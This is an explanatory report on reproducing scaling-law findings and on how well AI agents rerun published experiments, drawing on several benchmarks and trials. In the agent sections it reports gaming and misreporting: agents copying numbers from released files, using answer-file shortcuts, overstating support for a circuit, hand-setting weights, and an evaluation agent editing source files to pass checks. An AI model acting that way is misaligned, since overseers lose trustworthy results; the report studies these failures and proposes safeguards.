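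### The formula and the best model size

The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, calculated as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are penalties for having a finite model and finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, doubling N removes about a fifth of the penalty for finite model size.

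Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, known as FLOPs, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA·N^(−α−1) = βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1).

Solving for N gives the compute-optimal model size,

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

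The best model size therefore grows as C^a, with a = β/(α+β), and the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and both should grow at the same rate.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated a, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, at 0.73. It recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Its law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

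Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that a was about 0.50. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb.

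If compute grows a thousandfold, the model should be 155 times larger under the 2020 law (exponent 0.73) and 32 times larger under the 2022 law (exponent 0.50).

### What caused the disagreement

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first recovered Kaplan's result with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They call this a reproduction, but it is a replication in the sense used here, because they used a newer architecture and different data. They then corrected the method step by step on two datasets.

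| Setup | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's paper contains two exponents, a raw 0.88 and a 0.73 adjusted for batch size (the amount of text processed between weight updates).

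Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the model's output layer. This makes little difference for a large model, but in Porian's smallest models the omission excluded about 90% of the compute. Kaplan's warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) gradually rises, lasted 3,000 updates for every model. That was longer than the whole ideal training run for some small models, which needed extra tokens to get past it. As a result, the best model size at low budgets looked too small and the trend too steep. The fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred updates.

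Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction in update size later in training, but it mattered little. The final setup produced an exponent of about 0.5 without decay.

The power law fitted the 0.864 setup with an R² of 0.998, as good as the fit after every correction. The curve of best loss against compute was also nearly the same before and after the corrections, because the effects of undercounting compute and training the small models badly happened to cancel out. A package whose decision rule checked only the power law's fit, or only the loss curve, would therefore have accepted the wrong advice about model size.

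Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used Chinchilla's formula to simulate training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan had used. They left out the parameters in the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and the simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

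That explains the 0.73 but not the raw 0.88, and Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem. Both teams agree that the errors come from small models. This is awkward for low-compute reruns, since a sweep uses little compute by training small models.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, help to explain why some counting errors matter more than others. If every parameter count is too high by the same factor c, then

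A/N^α = (A·c^α)/(cN)^α,

so the fit absorbs the error into A and leaves α alone. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changes small models proportionally more than large ones, and this moved α anywhere from 0.199 to 0.481 in their tests. Leaving out the embeddings is closer to this second kind of error. Chinchilla's own published parameter counts differ from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%, but refitting with either set still gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

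### A refit from a published figure

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. Two gave about 0.5, but fitting the formula directly gave 0.454. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered the data from a figure in the original paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour, then refitted the formula to 240 of the 245 points.

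| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fit gives a = 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.45, using the exponents printed in the 2022 paper, which are rounded to two decimals. The refit gives 0.37/(0.35 + 0.37) ≈ 0.51, which agrees with the other two methods. The next table shows what each value of a implies when compute grows a thousandfold.

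| Exponent a | Model grows by | Data grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (Kaplan) | 155 times | 6 times |
| 0.50 (Chinchilla's other methods) | 32 times | 32 times |
| 0.45 (Chinchilla's original formula) | 23 times | 44 times |
| 0.51 (refit) | 35 times | 29 times |

Someone scaling up from a well-proportioned model of 1 billion parameters would train a model of 23 billion or 35 billion parameters, depending on which fit they trusted.

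The cause was that the original code averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best fit. Stopping early also explains the paper's narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The constants matter as well as the exponents. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, the formula for N* gives 41 billion parameters with the original values and 73 billion with the refit. Rounding the original exponents to two decimals lowers the first figure to 32 billion. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, in line with the refit.

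Such mistakes are hard to notice from a finished model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the waste from a bad split by comparing the compute spent with the compute a well-split run would need to reach the same loss. By that measure, if the refit is right, training a 41-billion-parameter model on Chinchilla's budget would waste only about 11% of the compute.

If Hoffmann and colleagues had released their data and fitting code, nobody would have needed to recover the data from the colours in a figure. But a package containing that code would have stopped the fit too early on every new set of models until someone inspected the code.

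### How fitting choices change the forecast

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling papers and found that most left out details needed to reproduce them. Some of those details have large effects. For example, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted only the 217 Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOPs and got exponents of about 0.56 to 0.57. At 0.57, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for a model about 50 times larger, compared with 35 times for the refit.

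Czech and colleagues mainly study a popular shortcut for finding the best model size. For each compute budget, researchers train models of several sizes, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. But the true curve is lopsided unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point is shifted from the true one. On Llama 3's published data, the shortcut gave a training token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste 6.5% of the compute. The two methods nearly agreed after Czech and colleagues removed runs far from the optimum and budgets whose curves were too flat to have a clear minimum.

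Even the direct method can fail to identify a single scaling law. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, the most optimistic and pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a given loss. Some of that range came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation doesn't always help, since two fits to artificial data that were within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose an algorithm that reports the range of predictions from all the near-best fits.

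Forecasts can still succeed. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, released a set of models called Delphi. The model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that Marin published a loss forecast in advance for a run with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. The loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, although the run used over 300 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

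This conflicts less with Mlodozeniec and Frei's result than it seems to, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, at Chinchilla's budget, a 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to about a 15% difference in compute, and a 1% error to almost a factor of two.

The choice of fitting method mattered for Delphi too. *Meta Models* (2026) used the 81 smaller runs to predict the loss of the seven larger ones. A Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs had an average error of 0.149, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's forecast. A general prediction model that learned to correct the formula's errors reduced the average error to 0.009, but its predictions were made after the results were public.

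Predicting benchmark scores is harder. The Delphi team first estimated how well a model would predict the text of correct solutions, then converted that estimate into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. When *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated this for a mathematics test, its measurements were within about 1% of the originals on average. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but the first step became inaccurate when the fit excluded enough of the larger models.

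### Open suites and the cost of a rerun

Several groups have released families of models so that others can study scaling without training their own. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite with the same architecture and order of training data at every size. According to *Hidden Holes* (2024), the models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a text collection. The Pile's host later took it down over copyright, which makes it harder to train new models to the same recipe. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 training datasets and 14 model sizes of up to 1 billion parameters, so researchers can see how the choice of data affects the scaling trend. Marin has released models trained at matched compute budgets on three datasets. For Delphi, it also released the recipe, the data behind its plots and the code that rebuilds the training mixture.

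OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, includes intermediate checkpoints, but its recent generations come in few sizes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) counts two sizes for OLMo-3's base models, compared with seven for Qwen2.5. Combining families doesn't solve this. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), which reanalysed four training runs from Pythia, Amber and OLMo 2, warns that size, data and recipe vary together, so a difference between two models could come from any of them.

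A suite can also have many sizes and still not show how to split a budget. If every model gets r tokens per parameter, then D = rN and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/r^β)/N^β.

When every model in a suite is trained at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, both penalties depend only on N, so we can't tell from the results which exponent belongs to the training data. *Universal scaling law* (2026) analyses two such suites. DataDecide uses 100 tokens per parameter throughout, and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 625 per active parameter. These suites can be used to forecast results for a larger model at the same ratio, but not to choose the ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) looked for public releases with at least six model sizes and a good spread of ratios, but most of those it screened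 had too few sizes.

Training a new sweep can be cheap. Porian and colleagues used 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for each experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule, and about twice that when every run needed its own schedule. At the prices and speeds assumed for Gemma Scope's dictionaries, that is roughly $210 or $415, plus $280 for tuning the optimiser. The real bill would be higher because small models use GPUs inefficiently, but the compute cost is still not far above the $200 in the earlier cost model. Checking a long-range forecast costs much more, since Delphi's largest run would cost about $139,000.

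The training recipe may need more work than the budget suggests. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) required debugging and partly rewriting the released training code for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Scaling up a recipe within one project can also make training less stable. When Marin moved its recipe from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the loss spiked far more often.

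Some reruns need no training because they replace only the evaluation stage of the package and keep the old models. *DUEL* (2026), for example, took a released grid of diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words, and measured their likelihoods exactly.

### New architectures and new data

Czech and colleagues also collected published exponents from many fields. The table shows some studies that changed one part of the setup.

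| Study | Estimates of a |
|---|---|
| xLSTM, web text | Transformer 0.575, xLSTM (a recurrent network) 0.547 |
| OLMo, web text | Transformer 0.458, hybrid 0.492, no standard attention 0.554 |
| Evo, DNA | Transformer 0.552, Mamba 0.388 |
| Protein sequences | Next-token prediction 0.578, masked prediction 0.776 |
| DeepSeek, three text datasets | 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578 |

The two estimates for transformers on web text differ by 0.117, more than the gap between architectures within either study. Replacing standard attention also lowered the exponent in one study and raised it in the other. Comparing a new architecture's exponent with a transformer's from an older paper is therefore nearly meaningless. A package should train both architectures in the same sweep, so that the transformer serves as a baseline.

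A program can also check automatically that the exponents for model size and data add up to 1, as they must if compute is proportional to N × D. In the Evo study they add up to 1.10 for the transformer and about 0.88 for Mamba, so either compute isn't proportional to N × D for those models or the separate fits are imprecise.

### Which parts carry over

The general pattern, in which loss falls as a power law towards a floor, has held up well. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions and predicted the results of five larger runs, which used up to 113 times the compute, to within 1%. The exact Chinchilla formula has held up less well. *Skaling* (2026) tested a version in which the model and data penalties interact instead of adding up. Its average error on 112 high-compute held-out runs was 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. *On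 the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible methods fit Chinchilla's own data better than the formula does but lead to roughly the same advice about model size.

Researchers disagree about the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that they are fixed and that only the coefficients need explaining. It puts α and β both at 1/3, which makes a exactly 0.5, and its analysis of the Chinchilla data gives 0.51. Published estimates range from below 0.4 to almost 0.8, but some of that spread may come from flawed experiments. Kaplan's estimate of 0.73, for example, came from small models, a miscount and poor tuning. For well-tuned transformers trained on text, 0.5 is a good default. In other settings, there is too little careful work to tell real differences from fitting errors.

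The constants do not carry over, because A and B depend on the data and on how researchers count parameters, and E depends on the test text and how the tokeniser splits it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that a law typically requires models from one family, with the same architecture and training data. The same applies to laws about other properties. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found smooth trends within model families, but researchers still need to measure a new family at a few sizes before they can use its trend to predict the next size.

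The procedure is most of what a package can pass on, provided the package stores rules for tuning each model instead of one model's settings. Kaplan's warm-up of 3,000 updates was a setting. Porian and colleagues replaced it with a rule that adjusts to each model's size, warming up for as many tokens as the model has parameters. The package should also count all parameters, vary the ratio of tokens to parameters and report every near-best fit.

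The package should test a prediction, since two sweeps can agree on an exponent because both contain the same mistake. Before training a larger model, the package would publish a predicted range for its loss, and the claim would hold if the measured loss fell inside that range. The range also needs a maximum width. If fits that are nearly as good as the best one disagree by a factor of 146 in compute, almost any result would count as a success, and the package should instead report that the sweep was too small to test the law.

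## Whether AI agents can carry out the reruns

Every kind of package leaves some work for each new model, such as writing an adapter, fixing code that a library update broke, or finding out why a result looks odd. In the earlier cost model, repairs and human checks cost more than 17 times as much as compute, so an AI agent that did this work reliably would make reruns far cheaper.

An agent's success can mean that the code ran, that the result matched the published number, or that the experiment tested the claim. An agent can run the code and match the number without testing the claim, and agents have sometimes matched the number without running the code.

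### From running code to rebuilding it

The easiest job for an agent is to run code that already works. In the hardest version of the benchmark CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's code, data and instructions, and must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. Princeton University's *CORE* reports that the best agent at first solved 22.2% of these tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several other agents solved 38. Two agents also solved all of a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics.

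CORE-Bench is therefore effectively saturated, but it contains only papers whose code was already confirmed to run. In the original version, 20 of the 45 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from output files that came with the code, and there were 15 errors in the tasks or their grading. These faults were hard to notice until agents were capable enough to run into them.

The task gets harder when part of the code is missing. In Kim and colleagues' AutoExperiment benchmark, an agent has to replace one or more functions deleted from a paper's otherwise working code. It can run the experiment to debug its work before answering, but Kim and colleagues removed all numerical results from the paper's text to prevent cheating. Each additional missing function is another chance to fail. If an agent had an 80% chance of restoring each function, independently of the others, it would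 restore both of two functions 64% of the time and all of five only 33% of the time. An adapter may also need several new functions to all be correct.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on papers in the form researchers release them. Their benchmark, RECLAIM, covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim. They fixed a target result, a tolerance and a compute budget before any agent started. For one paper on adapting an image model, the target is 79.42% accuracy on satellite photographs.

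The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. The best rate fell to 27% when the weights were missing and agents had to train the model, and to 15% when there was no code and agents had to implement the method from the paper.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so these rates probably understate what the strongest agents could do in September 2026. The samples are also small. Each agent tried each paper once, and a standard 95% confidence interval around the 41% rate runs from about 26% to 58%.

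*PaperBench* (2025) had already tested agents on rebuilding a paper without its code. This may be easier for agents in fields with lighter analysis. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. Both standards are looser than RECLAIM's tolerance, and the agents did not have to train any neural networks.

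| What the agent receives | Source | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Code known to run, and data | Nadgir and colleagues | 100% of 39 tasks |
| Code, data and weights, as released | Salunkhe and colleagues | 41% of 34 papers |
| Code and data, but no weights | Salunkhe and colleagues | 27% of 33 papers |
| The paper and public data, but no code | Salunkhe and colleagues | 15% of 33 papers |

The gap between 100% and 41% is surprising because agents had the authors' code in both cases. Weaker models explain some of the gap, but the agents in RECLAIM also had to work out which released scripts, models and settings produced the target result. In 18 of the 136 attempts on papers with full releases, they measured the wrong released file or model. The settings in seven papers differed from the released ones.

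A package removes most of this guesswork because it stores the exact procedure and a known result. The package's author does the work needed to turn a typical release into a CORE-Bench task, so an agent can start from the top row of the table. Writing the adapter for a new model is the part that still resembles filling in deleted functions.

### Why attempts fail

More compute would not have helped much in RECLAIM. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, agents used only 6.2% of the available GPU time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues had to estimate the budget for 80 of the 100 papers, so some budgets may have been too generous. Even so, the agents clearly stopped for reasons other than running out of compute.

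In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method from scratch and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, it ran the wrong experiment. In nine, it reported a number it had found in the released files.

In the largest group of failures, 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. These failures are the hardest to interpret. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper.

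Agents that used the original code succeeded more often. Agents ran the original main script in 79% of successful attempts (58 of 73) and 54% of failed ones. Nadgir and colleagues found a similar pattern when the code broke. Agents that diagnosed the fault and made a targeted repair succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the code and rewrote it succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches. Some agents probably rewrote the code only after a repair had failed, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that reruns a package should have to explain why it replaced any of the original code.

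The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, can matter as much as the model. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the CORE-Bench tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in CORE-Agent, so neither scaffold is better for every model.

Agents can't yet tell which of their own results need checking, though it would save a lot of human time if they could. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the answers were right, and no agent could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and the audit confirmed 10 of its attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the audit confirmed 27.

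Agents can still save time under supervision. In a randomised experiment, five members of Nadgir and colleagues' team reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. They took 2.11 times as long without one, and in 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, it needed no help after setup. The experiment did not measure accuracy, because the team had no independent check on the results. At RECLAIM's average price of $12.21 per attempt, or $66 per confirmed reproduction, the agent is a small part of the total cost.

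### When a matching number is not enough

Many analyses can produce the same number, and a paper often doesn't contain enough detail to choose between them. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that eleven left at least one choice open. The researchers also studied another astronomy paper in more detail and built twelve versions of its analysis, all of which ran. The resulting length scales ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one version gave the published value of about 2.70. An agent that tried versions until the number matched would have reached the published value, perhaps without knowing why that version was appropriate.

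In a rerun, the agent can't use a published number as a target, because nobody has published one for the new model. It should therefore first reproduce the package's stored result on the old model, which shows that it has set up the experiment correctly, and then change only the adapter. If it also chose among twelve analyses on the new model, it could report almost any result in their range.

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) found that prompting an agent to replicate a paper does not reliably make it check whether its evidence supports the paper's claims. They built a workflow around the agent to add those checks.

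Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, tried to train a model to be better at replicating research. They created Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 GPU to recreate the figure. That is often too little time and compute to run the original experiment, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim.

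Their agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a coding agent running OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. During training, a judge model scored each attempt on:

- how closely the new figure resembled the original;
- how well the results supported the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment carried out what the paper describes;
- how well the agent used its compute;
- whether the agent followed its instructions without cheating.

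Reinforcement learning then made highly scored behaviour more likely. The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but Faraday had trained on those tasks with rewards from the same kind of judge. A fairer comparison uses the tasks on scientific papers, which it had not trained on. It beat both models on 60% of those, with an average lead of 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

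One figure in the paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring a game, tests whether those skills help it with unfamiliar tasks. The best Claude attempt to reproduce it gave the agent a library that already contained skills for the target tasks. The code ran, but the agent had learned nothing, so the experiment could not test whether learned skills help. Faraday included the exploration phase and then tested the skills it produced.

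In another task, a small network had to learn to generate a regular rhythm, and training failed at first. Faraday's coding agent began to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. Falck and colleagues took these examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Falck and colleagues also tried something closer to a rerun by making two new tasks from each of ten papers. One task kept the claim but changed the dataset or environment, and the other kept the setting but changed the claim. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. This is encouraging, but nobody had checked whether the judge was reliable on tasks that, like every real rerun, have no original figure to compare against.

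They warn against treating Faraday's failure on a paper as evidence against that paper, because it failed on several whose results they have good reason to trust. The same caution should apply when an agent reports that a packaged finding no longer holds.

### Reproducing a conference in nineteen days

The largest trial so far ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, invited people to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. A judge model rated at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and at least one as falsified or contested in 23%. It rated 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

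The 51% and 23% figures depend heavily on how many claims people checked, which was about 16 per paper. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being verified, 56% of papers would have at least one verified claim. The 51% is therefore weak evidence that the average paper is sound, and for the same reason the 23% is weak evidence that many papers are seriously wrong.

The event found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens (filler that makes texts the same length). In another case, short experiments had missed counterexamples that appeared only in long runs. Some of the papers' authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them. However, some of the participants' claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong on review.

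For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. A single agent would have reported one of those results with no sign that another team would disagree. A simple safeguard would be to have several agents write the adapter separately and ask a person to check when they disagree. The agents should use different models, since copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

One logbook shows how an agent can run an experiment unrelated to the claim it is supposed to test. The paper claimed that processing long texts in segments reduces peak memory to about a sixth of the usual amount while the model reads the prompt. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, had access to Claude Haiku 4.5 only through an online service that doesn't report memory use. The agent instead gave Claude ten mathematics problems, with two attempts at each. Claude solved three, all on the first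 attempt. The logbook lists this as a small-scale test of the memory claim and describes the results as "directionally consistent" with it. It then uses the same ten problems, with the same wording, as evidence for another claim, about the paper's architecture.

No score on those problems could have been evidence against either claim. The paper's method would need the same amount of memory whether Claude solved all ten or none. The logbook rightly labels both results as toy-scale and marks the paper's other four claims as inconclusive, but the memory claim should also have been marked "Does not apply".

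By contrast, a second logbook, *Falsification logbook*, ran no models. It recalculated figures from the tables in a paper about relational reasoning and marked all six claims it examined as false. For example, the paper claimed that scores fall by 45% as the problems get harder, but the logbook calculated 35% from the paper's own data. This kind of check takes seconds and can catch real mistakes. But 35% is still a large fall, so the recalculation corrects the number without casting much doubt on the finding.

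The event's rules also allowed something close to a rerun. The instructions for agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, let them replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's main contribution and they documented the change. A positive result with the replacement is evidence that the finding extends to another model, but after a negative result the finding may still be true of the original model. Recording these results under "reproduction" obscures the difference between testing the original finding and testing whether it extends to another model.

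### Judge models as graders

The 6,816 logbooks were too many for any team of people to read closely in the time available, so the event relied on a judge model. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the judge was instructed to treat each agent's assessment of its own work as untrusted, and that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) adds that the organisers reviewed the winning logbooks themselves instead of relying on the leaderboard.

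RECLAIM used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. It traced each reported number to the run that produced it, compared the experiment with the fixed target, and recalculated results from the saved files when the evidence was unclear. If it found a serious violation, such as a number copied from the paper, the scoring program set the score to zero. The judge did not repeat the experiments, so it could check only the evidence the agent left behind.

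Three human graders scored the same attempts, one grader per attempt, without seeing the judge's scores. To measure agreement, let a be the number of attempts that both the judge and a human counted as reproduced, b the number that only the judge did, and c the number that only the human did. Then

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

which is 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.82. Suppose that the human graders, like the judge, had counted 73 attempts as reproduced. An F1 of 0.82 would then mean that they agreed on about 60 of them, and that a human would have rejected the other 13 that the judge accepted. A judge at this level is good enough to estimate an overall success rate, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. It is less reliable for deciding whether one particular finding still holds. PaperBench's judge reached a similar F1 of 0.83, but for single items on a grading checklist.

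Agreement was much lower in Replica, where the judge had to rank the quality of whole attempts. Falck and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the fraction of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings.

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
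| Judge and human experts | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |

Guessing would match an expert's order on half of the pairs, so the judge did only slightly better than chance. The experts did not agree much with each other either. Falck and colleagues had chosen tasks where two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement on typical tasks is probably higher. In a separate study of 41 attempts where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, human experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29.

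The judge model's scores matched each other across repeated runs far more often than they matched people's scores. Falck and colleagues averaged several runs to reduce noise, but averaging reduces only random variation, not consistent bias. If a package uses a judge model, close agreement between repeated scores therefore does not show that the scores are right.

AI judges do better when they can run the code. Bai and colleagues' evaluation agent, MechEvalAgent, agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its checks of interpretability projects. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Both restricted versions gave failing marks to too many projects.

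### Moving an experiment to a new model

MechEvalAgent is especially relevant to reruns because one of its checks tests whether a finding extends to a new model. Of the 30 projects it examined, ten were agents' replications of published work, ten were agents' answers to open-ended questions, and ten were code that people had released with their own papers. Bai and colleagues report a reproducibility failure in over 90% of the projects. This is a strict count, since MechEvalAgent ran three times and a single failure in any run was enough for a project to be included.

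Some of the 51 problems that human reviewers missed would have been very hard to find without running the code. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The results differed because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The higher correlation was stronger evidence for the circuit, but the discrepancy showed that the report had not described the experiment accurately.

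In another project, the agent's code ran, but the agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the known circuit for indirect object identification, even though the circuit it tested retained −4.2% of the full model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered from the published work. In a rerun, this could make a well-known finding appear to hold on every new model.

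The check on new models was the weakest part of the evaluation. MechEvalAgent sometimes tested only something very general, such as whether the new model's early layers have a similar function, which human experts considered insufficient. Large size differences between the models made detailed comparison difficult. An agent can meet an instruction to "test whether the finding holds on a new model" in this shallow way unless the package specifies which components, inputs and thresholds to compare.

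In one project, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium and carried on if the chosen model failed to load. A human reviewer noticed the switch and criticised the agent for not justifying it, while MechEvalAgent found the line of code responsible. In an unattended rerun, a fallback like this could report GPT-2 Medium's result under the new model's name. The program should record which weights it loaded and stop if they are the wrong ones.

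Evaluation agents can also interfere with the test. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes violated its instructions by editing a project's source files to make a check pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. A package can similarly let the agent write the adapter but prevent it from changing the inputs, the metric or the decision rule.

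These tests still reveal little about how well an agent recognises that a finding no longer holds. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks include only reproducible results, so an agent that always reported success would look reliable. It adds claims from the social and behavioural sciences that people have already tried and failed to replicate. Such tests may become easier to set up outside benchmarks. *VERITAS* (2026) notes that most replication agents work only within their own benchmark, and introduces a general tool that accepts any paper, code repository or both.

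Packaged experiments can often be tested easily on a case where the claim is false. Before an agent runs the induction-head test on a new model, it could run its adapter on a two-layer transformer known to have induction heads, a one-layer transformer and Mamba. The correct results are "holds", "fails" and "does not apply", respectively. If the agent returns anything else, a person can find the mistake before the new model's result enters the record.

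## Which findings depend on human judgement

The agents in the reproduction trials worked on claims that people had already chosen and designed tests for. A complete study has at least six steps: choosing a question, defining the construct, designing the experiment and its controls, running it, interpreting the result, and deciding which results matter enough to act on. The evidence on automation differs a great deal from step to step.

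### From the question to the run

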